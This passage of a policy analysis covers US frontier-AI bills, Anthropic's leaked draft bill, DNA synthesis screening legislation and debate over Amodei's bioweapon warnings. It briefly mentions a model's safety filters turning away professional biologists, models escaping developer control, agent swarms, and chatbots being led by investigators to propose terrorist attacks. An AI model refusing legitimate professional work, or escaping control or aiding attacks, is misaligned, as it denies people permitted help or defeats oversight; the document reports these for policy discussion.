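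Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That principle is reasonable, but the comparison is difficult for assessors. A model might speed up the search for cancer drugs and also slightly raise the chance of a pandemic, and neither effect is easy to estimate.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far. He liked that it leaves technical standards to people who can update them. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But King found two weaknesses. A company with huge spending but no revenue would escape the strictest requirements, because they apply only to companies with both. The government also could raise, but not lower, the amount of computing that defines a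 frontier model.

That could become a problem. Amodei told the Senate that training methods become twice as efficient every year. If he is right, a model that needs 10^26 calculations to train today will need only an eighth as many in three years, and an equally dangerous new model could fall below the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would still not give Amodei what he asked for in 2023, because a developer could release a model without first passing a government test, as long as it published its report by the time of release. But the bill would require outsiders to regularly assess the largest companies' precautions, which no federal law does now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a critic of the June draft, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

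The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

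On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been sharing confidentially with congressional offices. Safety advocates, often the company's allies, criticised the draft for days. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, long seen as promoting safety, was on the defensive.

The critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. The table combines King's account of that bill with Hashim's (2026) account of the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

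| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can assess a company | Organisations with a licence from the Commerce Department | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Can the department set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| State laws on frontier models | Overrides new rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure | Similar, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

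Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could ask a court to block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm would have to exceed a billion dollars in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries. Evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours.

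Amodei's 2023 proposal would have required a company to show that its model met a standard before releasing it, while the draft would let the company release the model unless the government proved in court that it was dangerous. That would be especially hard to prove in biology. Anthropic has said that it's difficult to be fully confident whether any of its models has passed the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A judge who owed no deference to the department's experts would probably find it even harder to call a danger imminent.

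Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model could do to the developer and the public, but wouldn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Bullock expected evaluators without licences to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

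Anthropic had reason to involve a court, because a government that can block a model without one can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thought the draft showed the fears of a firm that "a capricious executive branch" had already targeted. He also praised the draft for its provisions on security at AI companies and for dealing with the risks of AI that automates AI research, which the FRONTIER Act did not.

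Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft was written at policymakers' request and put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language. He said it left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, people will read it as the company's request. Cimino also admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it.

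### Should testing be compulsory?

By the autumn of 2026, the largest AI companies no longer opposed federal rules in principle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a national framework on 2 June that would turn state laws such as California's into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", including testing standards and independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The disagreement is now mostly about how strict the rules should be and who should enforce them.

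Supporters of compulsory testing argue that a company under commercial pressure can't be trusted to examine itself. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, told the September 2026 hearing that the country couldn't rely on voluntary commitments that might be "just empty declarations". Another argument is that outsiders can't check Anthropic's biology tests, because the company keeps the details private for good reasons. Government testers could see the questions and answers in confidence, so the public wouldn't have to rely on the company alone.

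Some people would prefer to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Hawley announced a bill in September that would make AI companies liable for reckless design. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which developers pay for damage even if they were careful. Liability could work well for hacking, where victims can often show what happened and how much it cost. It's much less suited to a pandemic, because no company could pay for all the damage, and a verdict would come after the people a test might have protected had died.

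Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were more worried about losing to China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country had to keep innovating. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly accused the Chinese Communist Party of wanting to destroy the American way of life, and said the country had to stay competitive. Amodei had accepted in 2023 that strict tests might slow American companies down, and he relied on chip controls to make that slowdown acceptable. As the government loosens those controls, the risk of losing to China becomes a stronger objection to the tests.

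The tests are another difficulty. Many written biology tests no longer distinguish between leading models, and laboratory trials take longer than the time between releases. Congress would also have to decide what standard a model must meet. If a developer had to prove that its model couldn't help a novice even without safeguards, Claude Opus 4 and probably every stronger model since would have failed. If inspectors tested the model with its safeguards on, they would mainly be testing the filters. That would be useful for a chatbot on a company's own computers, but not for an open-weight model.

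These problems are good reasons to begin with outside assessors and rules that can change, as the FRONTIER Act does, but weaker reasons to leave testing voluntary, because companies already have to make the same uncertain decision about their own products before every release. Critics also make a separate claim that heavy regulation would favour Anthropic and other large companies.

CBS News reported on 18 November that Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, was preparing more hearings after government investigators got four leading chatbots to propose terrorist attacks.

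### What DNA sellers check

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA and RNA to develop vaccines, study diseases and engineer useful microbes. In DNA synthesis screening, the seller compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and confirms that the buyer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for the product. If something looks worrying, the seller can ask questions or refuse the order.

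Amodei didn't mention screening in his 2023 testimony, which was about AI models and the chips they run on. But screening has an advantage over most of the measures he did request, because it doesn't depend on which model a person used. A seller can refuse an order whether the buyer got advice from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. Screening also takes effect when someone tries to buy the physical materials a plan requires.

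Screening controls access to materials, which the weapons researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a smaller barrier than lack of practical skill. If she is right, screening would stop few attackers who would otherwise have succeeded. But if AI gradually replaces some of that skill, access to materials becomes a more important barrier, and screening becomes more worthwhile.

American sellers screen largely by choice. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) said many leading U.S. biotechnology firms already follow standards like those in the latest Senate bill. Biden's 2023 order tried to encourage screening through federal research money, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported it, so screening has kept federal support through a change of administration better than most AI policy has.

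### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. They announced it on 4 February. Klobuchar had attended the 2023 hearing but not asked about biology. In a statement from Cotton's office, she said that companies selling genetic material should know who their customers are and how they will use it.

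The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the commerce secretary a year to write the rules. Sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and of the equipment that makes them, would have to screen orders against an official list of worrying sequences and verify their customers. The secretary would keep the list up to date and review the rules at least every two years. Inspectors would audit sellers and test them at random intervals. Breaking the screening rules could cost a company up to $750,000 and an individual up to $500,000.

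The bill would require anyone who receives federal funds to buy from sellers that follow the rules. This would give sellers another reason to comply, since universities and research institutes are important customers. The bill allows exemptions for clearly harmless products so that ordinary research doesn't slow down. It would also have NIST develop standards and evaluate screening methods, much as Amodei wanted the agency to do for AI.

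The bill would also give the White House 90 days to assess how federal agencies oversee biological risks and to plan improvements. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcomed this in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* because they think the United States lacks clear and accountable oversight of such risks.

AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes two more bills, one that would direct NIST to write technical standards for screening and another that would make screening compulsory.

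### Why three AI executives supported it

In early June 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening. Dozens of specialists in the life sciences and national security also signed. The Foundation for American Innovation, where King works, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

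The letter rests on the same premise as Amodei's testimony, that a lack of knowledge has helped keep biological weapons from people who want them. It said there was "a real possibility" that AI would "meaningfully erode" this barrier. If knowledge becomes easier to get, it makes sense to guard the materials more carefully. The letter also asked Congress to make sellers keep records of their orders, which could help investigators trace the source of an attack.

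The executives were asking for rules on another industry, which is easier than asking for rules on their own. But some companies that would have to follow the rules also wanted them. Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA, signed the letter, and several firms had already endorsed the Cotton–Klobuchar bill. A law would put the same costs on all sellers, including those that already pay for careful screening.

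Josh Wentzel, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". It's simpler than testing AI because a seller can compare an order with a list, and there is no agreed list of what a safe model must be unable to do.

Even so, the bill has moved slowly. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in January, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in June that it was still pending in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Even if it became law before then, the commerce secretary would have until about the end of 2027 to write the rules, well over a year after Amodei's three-year forecast period ended.

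## Has Amodei kept to the warning, and does it serve his company?

Dario Amodei has kept warning about biological weapons since 2023, and some of what he says now is stronger than his testimony. But he has stopped giving a date for the danger, and for a time he asked for much weaker laws than he had proposed to the Senate. Some critics think the warnings help Anthropic, while others think the company doesn't take them seriously enough.

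### A smaller request in 2025

In June 2025 Amodei wrote an essay for the New York Times against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. *Anthropic’s CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium* quotes him as calling the ban "far too blunt an instrument". He wanted a federal transparency standard instead. Unlike his 2023 proposal, this standard wouldn't require a model to pass any test.

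The timing was awkward because Anthropic had put stricter biological safeguards on Claude Opus 4 only a month earlier, and the period Amodei had given in his Senate testimony was about to begin.

He explained his reasons a year later, in the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that it was clear in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons that could threaten millions of people. But it was much less clear how to test for the danger or reduce it, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, for the same reason.

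That is a sensible argument, but he didn't make it to the senators in 2023. He told them that compulsory testing had to happen fast, and he wanted Congress to fund research on the tests alongside the rules. In the 2026 essay he returned to compulsory testing, this time by qualified outsiders and for four dangers, including biological weapons. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

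### The January 2026 essay

Amodei gave his fullest account of the biological danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026. It differs from his testimony in several ways.

| | Testimony, July 2023 | Essay, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might attack | A much larger set of actors | People of average ability, including disturbed loners |
| What AI would supply | Missing pieces of expert knowledge | The knowledge, and coaching over weeks or months |
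| What models could already do | Some steps, unreliably | Supply nearly all the knowledge, or possibly all of it |
| What he feared | That the ability would spread within two to three years | A major attack at some point over a few years |

The new part of the argument is about motive. People with the skill to make a biological weapon, Amodei wrote, usually have a long education and a promising career to lose, so very few of them want to kill large numbers of people. A disturbed loner may want to but lacks the skill and discipline. AI could give the loner the abilities of a virologist with a doctorate.

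Amodei compared this help to technical support, with a model guiding someone through a long process and sorting out problems along the way. Anthropic had given much the same answer in 2025 to critics who stress tacit knowledge. His 2026 essay also describes the attackers who might gain most as "the unskilled ones". In 2023, the word "unskilled" had come from a Reuters reporter, not from Amodei.

Amodei thought the best objection, which he had rarely heard, was that people who could use AI this way might not want to, because an attacker might get infected, couldn't easily choose the victims, and would need months of patience. He called this "very flimsy protection", since terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have put great effort into attacks and the motive has to arise only once. He didn't expect an attack as soon as one became widely possible, but thought the risk would add up across millions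 of people.

How fast the risk adds up depends on what share of the people able to make such a weapon would try each year, which nobody knows. Suppose ten million people had the ability. If one in ten million of them tried each year, at least one attempt would occur in about 63 per cent of years, but if only one in a billion tried, that would fall to about 1 per cent. The essay doesn't estimate this rate, and the historical record is too sparse to provide an estimate.

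Amodei wrote that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements of uplift showed that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He didn't say what counted as success or how many people took part. A doubling is consistent with the main result of the laboratory trial of 153 novices, which came out the following month, while a tripling is just outside the trial's plausible range. But the trial measured practical work, and Anthropic's published studies from that period mostly measured written plans.

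He was also too confident about the past. He wrote that by the end of 2023, models were "clearly" providing information beyond what Google could give for some steps. The trials that RAND and OpenAI published in January 2024 found no statistically significant benefit over the internet alone. Anthropic may have had better private evidence, but the public evidence wasn't clear.

He was more careful about the current danger. Two and a half years after the hearing, he thought models were "likely now approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, though not in biology, through the whole process. He also raised a more distant possibility, that much more capable models might help someone create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. He acknowledged that scientists were very uncertain about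 it.

### What happened to the deadline

Amodei was due to meet senators privately on 10 February 2026, two weeks after the essay appeared. Rabello reported that Amodei would discuss AI policy with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, and described him as an outspoken advocate of stronger export curbs. The committee oversees export controls, which would explain why he was meeting its members. Birnbaum listed export controls and AI regulation as topics for Amodei's meeting with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the same committee. Neither report mentions biological weapons, but both came out the day before the meetings, so they aren't evidence of what he told the senators.

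In the June essay, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had shown AI's risks to cybersecurity were real, and that biological risks "may soon follow". The three years he had given the senators were less than two months from ending, and "soon" is much harder to check than a number of years.

By September he was more worried about AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, than about biological weapons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable, so that work on safety could keep up. The essay mentions bioterrorism together with cyberattacks in a list of risks. He set a new deadline, warning that AI might be able to lead a dangerous swarm of agents within six to 12 months, as The Intelligencer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reported. He also thought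 a slowdown could allow "an extra year or two" for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

This reverses the order in his Senate testimony, where he presented biology as the nearer danger. Faster progress may have justified the change. People who cite his recent deadlines as warnings about biological weapons are mistaken.

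In his most recent statement on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether anyone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. This is also his most conditional statement on the subject, though his written testimony had a similar condition.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's January essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements. That's fair about the basic fear, but less true of the deadline and the laws he wanted.

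### The charge of self-interest

People have suspected that Anthropic's financial interests affect its views on safety since at least 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley asked about Google's stake in the company. The suspicion has grown as Anthropic has grown. One version is that the warnings lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and smaller ones can't.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, made a mild form of this argument on the day the January essay came out. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) praised Amodei for writing down his principles and thought policymakers should listen to him. But he noted that Amodei had "significant skin in the game", and warned that high compliance costs or vague safety standards could favour established companies. That would concentrate power, one of the dangers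 Amodei describes.

In June 2026, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Amodei's new proposals would lead people to accuse Anthropic of trying to "lock in its own dominance" and to call his frightening scenarios a marketing ploy.

Others had already suggested the second idea or soon did. A company that says its product could help build a weapon also implies that the product is very powerful. Quartz wrote that the January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". On 1 July, Crilly (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner that a security expert called Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI "pure hype".

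By the autumn the criticism had become openly political. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, described an effort by President Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". In January Amodei had himself warned against "doomerism", which he described as a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk.

On 5 October Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei, accusing him of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing commentary". Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reported that Moreno couldn't understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Moreno put the valuation under discussion at close to $2 trillion. He cited Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI would go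 "really, really badly", and complained that Amodei didn't tell people how the technology could defend them.

Moreno's complaint in this letter is nearly the opposite of the accusations of hype, though people sometimes group them together. If the warnings were good advertising, they wouldn't seem so inconsistent with a share sale. The passages Stan quotes are about extinction and AI in general, not whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

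### Would the rules help Anthropic?

They could, because a safety test costs roughly the same whoever pays for it. Moreno wrote that the $2 trillion valuation was about 42 times Anthropic's revenue, which implies revenue of about $48 billion. A $5 million test would cost Anthropic about 0.01 per cent of its revenue, compared with 1 per cent for a company with revenue of $500 million.

Anthropic has tried to limit this effect in its proposals. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework the company published with Amodei's June essay, would cover a model only if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations and its developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt. However, Frazier reported that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions in the state laws spare them, and a fast-growing start-up would have to prepare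 for the rules before they applied.

Open-weight developers have a better case. The framework would require large developers to secure their model weights against theft, and it's hard to see how a company that publishes its weights could comply. A rule against releasing dangerous models without working safeguards would also affect open models most. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if its open competitors had to withdraw. But anyone who sincerely believed the January essay would propose the same rule, so the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show why Amodei supports it.

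### Amodei's replies

In his written testimony in 2023, Amodei asked why he would develop AI if he thought it so dangerous, and gave three answers. He said its benefits would be profound if people could reduce the risks, and that if the United States gave the technology up, its adversaries would have it instead. He also said the best protections against powerful AI often need powerful AI, so a company at the frontier can develop them and warn others. All three answers explain why he builds AI and also justify Anthropic's business, but they don't address whether his rules would favour him.

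He accepted that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown", which is better evidence of sincerity because a slowdown would affect Anthropic too. The costs Anthropic already bears are also better evidence. In the January essay he wrote that the classifiers that block dangerous biology account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. The filters on Claude Fable 5 later turned away professional biologists who might have been good customers, which a company wouldn't normally do just to advertise its product.

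Amodei worried that competitors could save money by removing their classifiers or never adding any. A law requiring classifiers would help Anthropic by ending its cost disadvantage, and it would also protect the public if the danger is real.

In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a commentary on the June essay, Ojha points out that Amodei made these arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and still makes them now that Anthropic leads. He therefore didn't invent them to protect a lead. But they could have served him even then, because a company that is behind may gain from rules that slow the leader.

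Agreement from Amodei's rivals is limited evidence that his warning isn't self-serving. Rivals signed the June 2026 letter on DNA synthesis screening, and The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among them. But the letter asked for rules on DNA sellers, which wouldn't favour Anthropic over its rivals, and large AI companies share many interests. Support from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell is stronger evidence. They were professors when they voiced related fears at the 2023 hearing, and Russell's plan to force dangerous systems off the market could have hurt Anthropic badly.

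### Critics who think Anthropic does too little

Some critics accept the warnings and ask why the company doesn't act on them. In August 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wrote to Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg and told them to "stand by your words" and pause AI development. He quoted promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop if their models became too dangerous, and said that moment had come.

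Sanders based his demand partly on the risk of biological weapons. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that he cited a new study in the journal Science in which researchers had used AI to create new viruses. He feared that such work, if misused, could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. The study gives reason to worry about what scientists can do with AI, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can teach a novice to do the same.

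In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His letter got more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed. His own call for a slowdown came out the same month, but Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thought it fell well short and pointed to Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

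Anthropic can reply that its warning about biology concerns models without safeguards, and that its own models have them, so selling them is consistent with the warning. But Anthropic also helps push other developers to advance faster, including open-weight developers whose models don't have its filters. Amodei answers that others would reach the same capabilities anyway. That is probably true, but without Anthropic they might take longer.

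The company's record on its own promises is mixed too. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said he thought its commitments "have held up pretty well" and that competitors had followed its example. Anthropic has since reworded its higher biological threshold, and the new wording appears to raise it. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework, but the draft bill that leaked in October was weak enough to anger many of the company's allies.

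### Motive and truth

Amodei's warnings could be true even if he gained from every one of them. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Making sacrifices for the warnings wouldn't prove them true either, since people can give up a great deal for a false belief.

Amodei's interests matter most where outsiders have to take his word, as with the claim that models may double or triple the likelihood of success. Anthropic made that measurement and kept it private. Giving independent testers access to the questions and results would do more to settle the claim than arguing about his sincerity. His interests matter little for the laboratory trial of novices, which a non-profit ran and described in detail.

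Anthropic also has an interest in finding less danger when it decides whether a new model is safe enough to sell. Its judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold therefore deserves at least as much outside scrutiny as Amodei's warnings.
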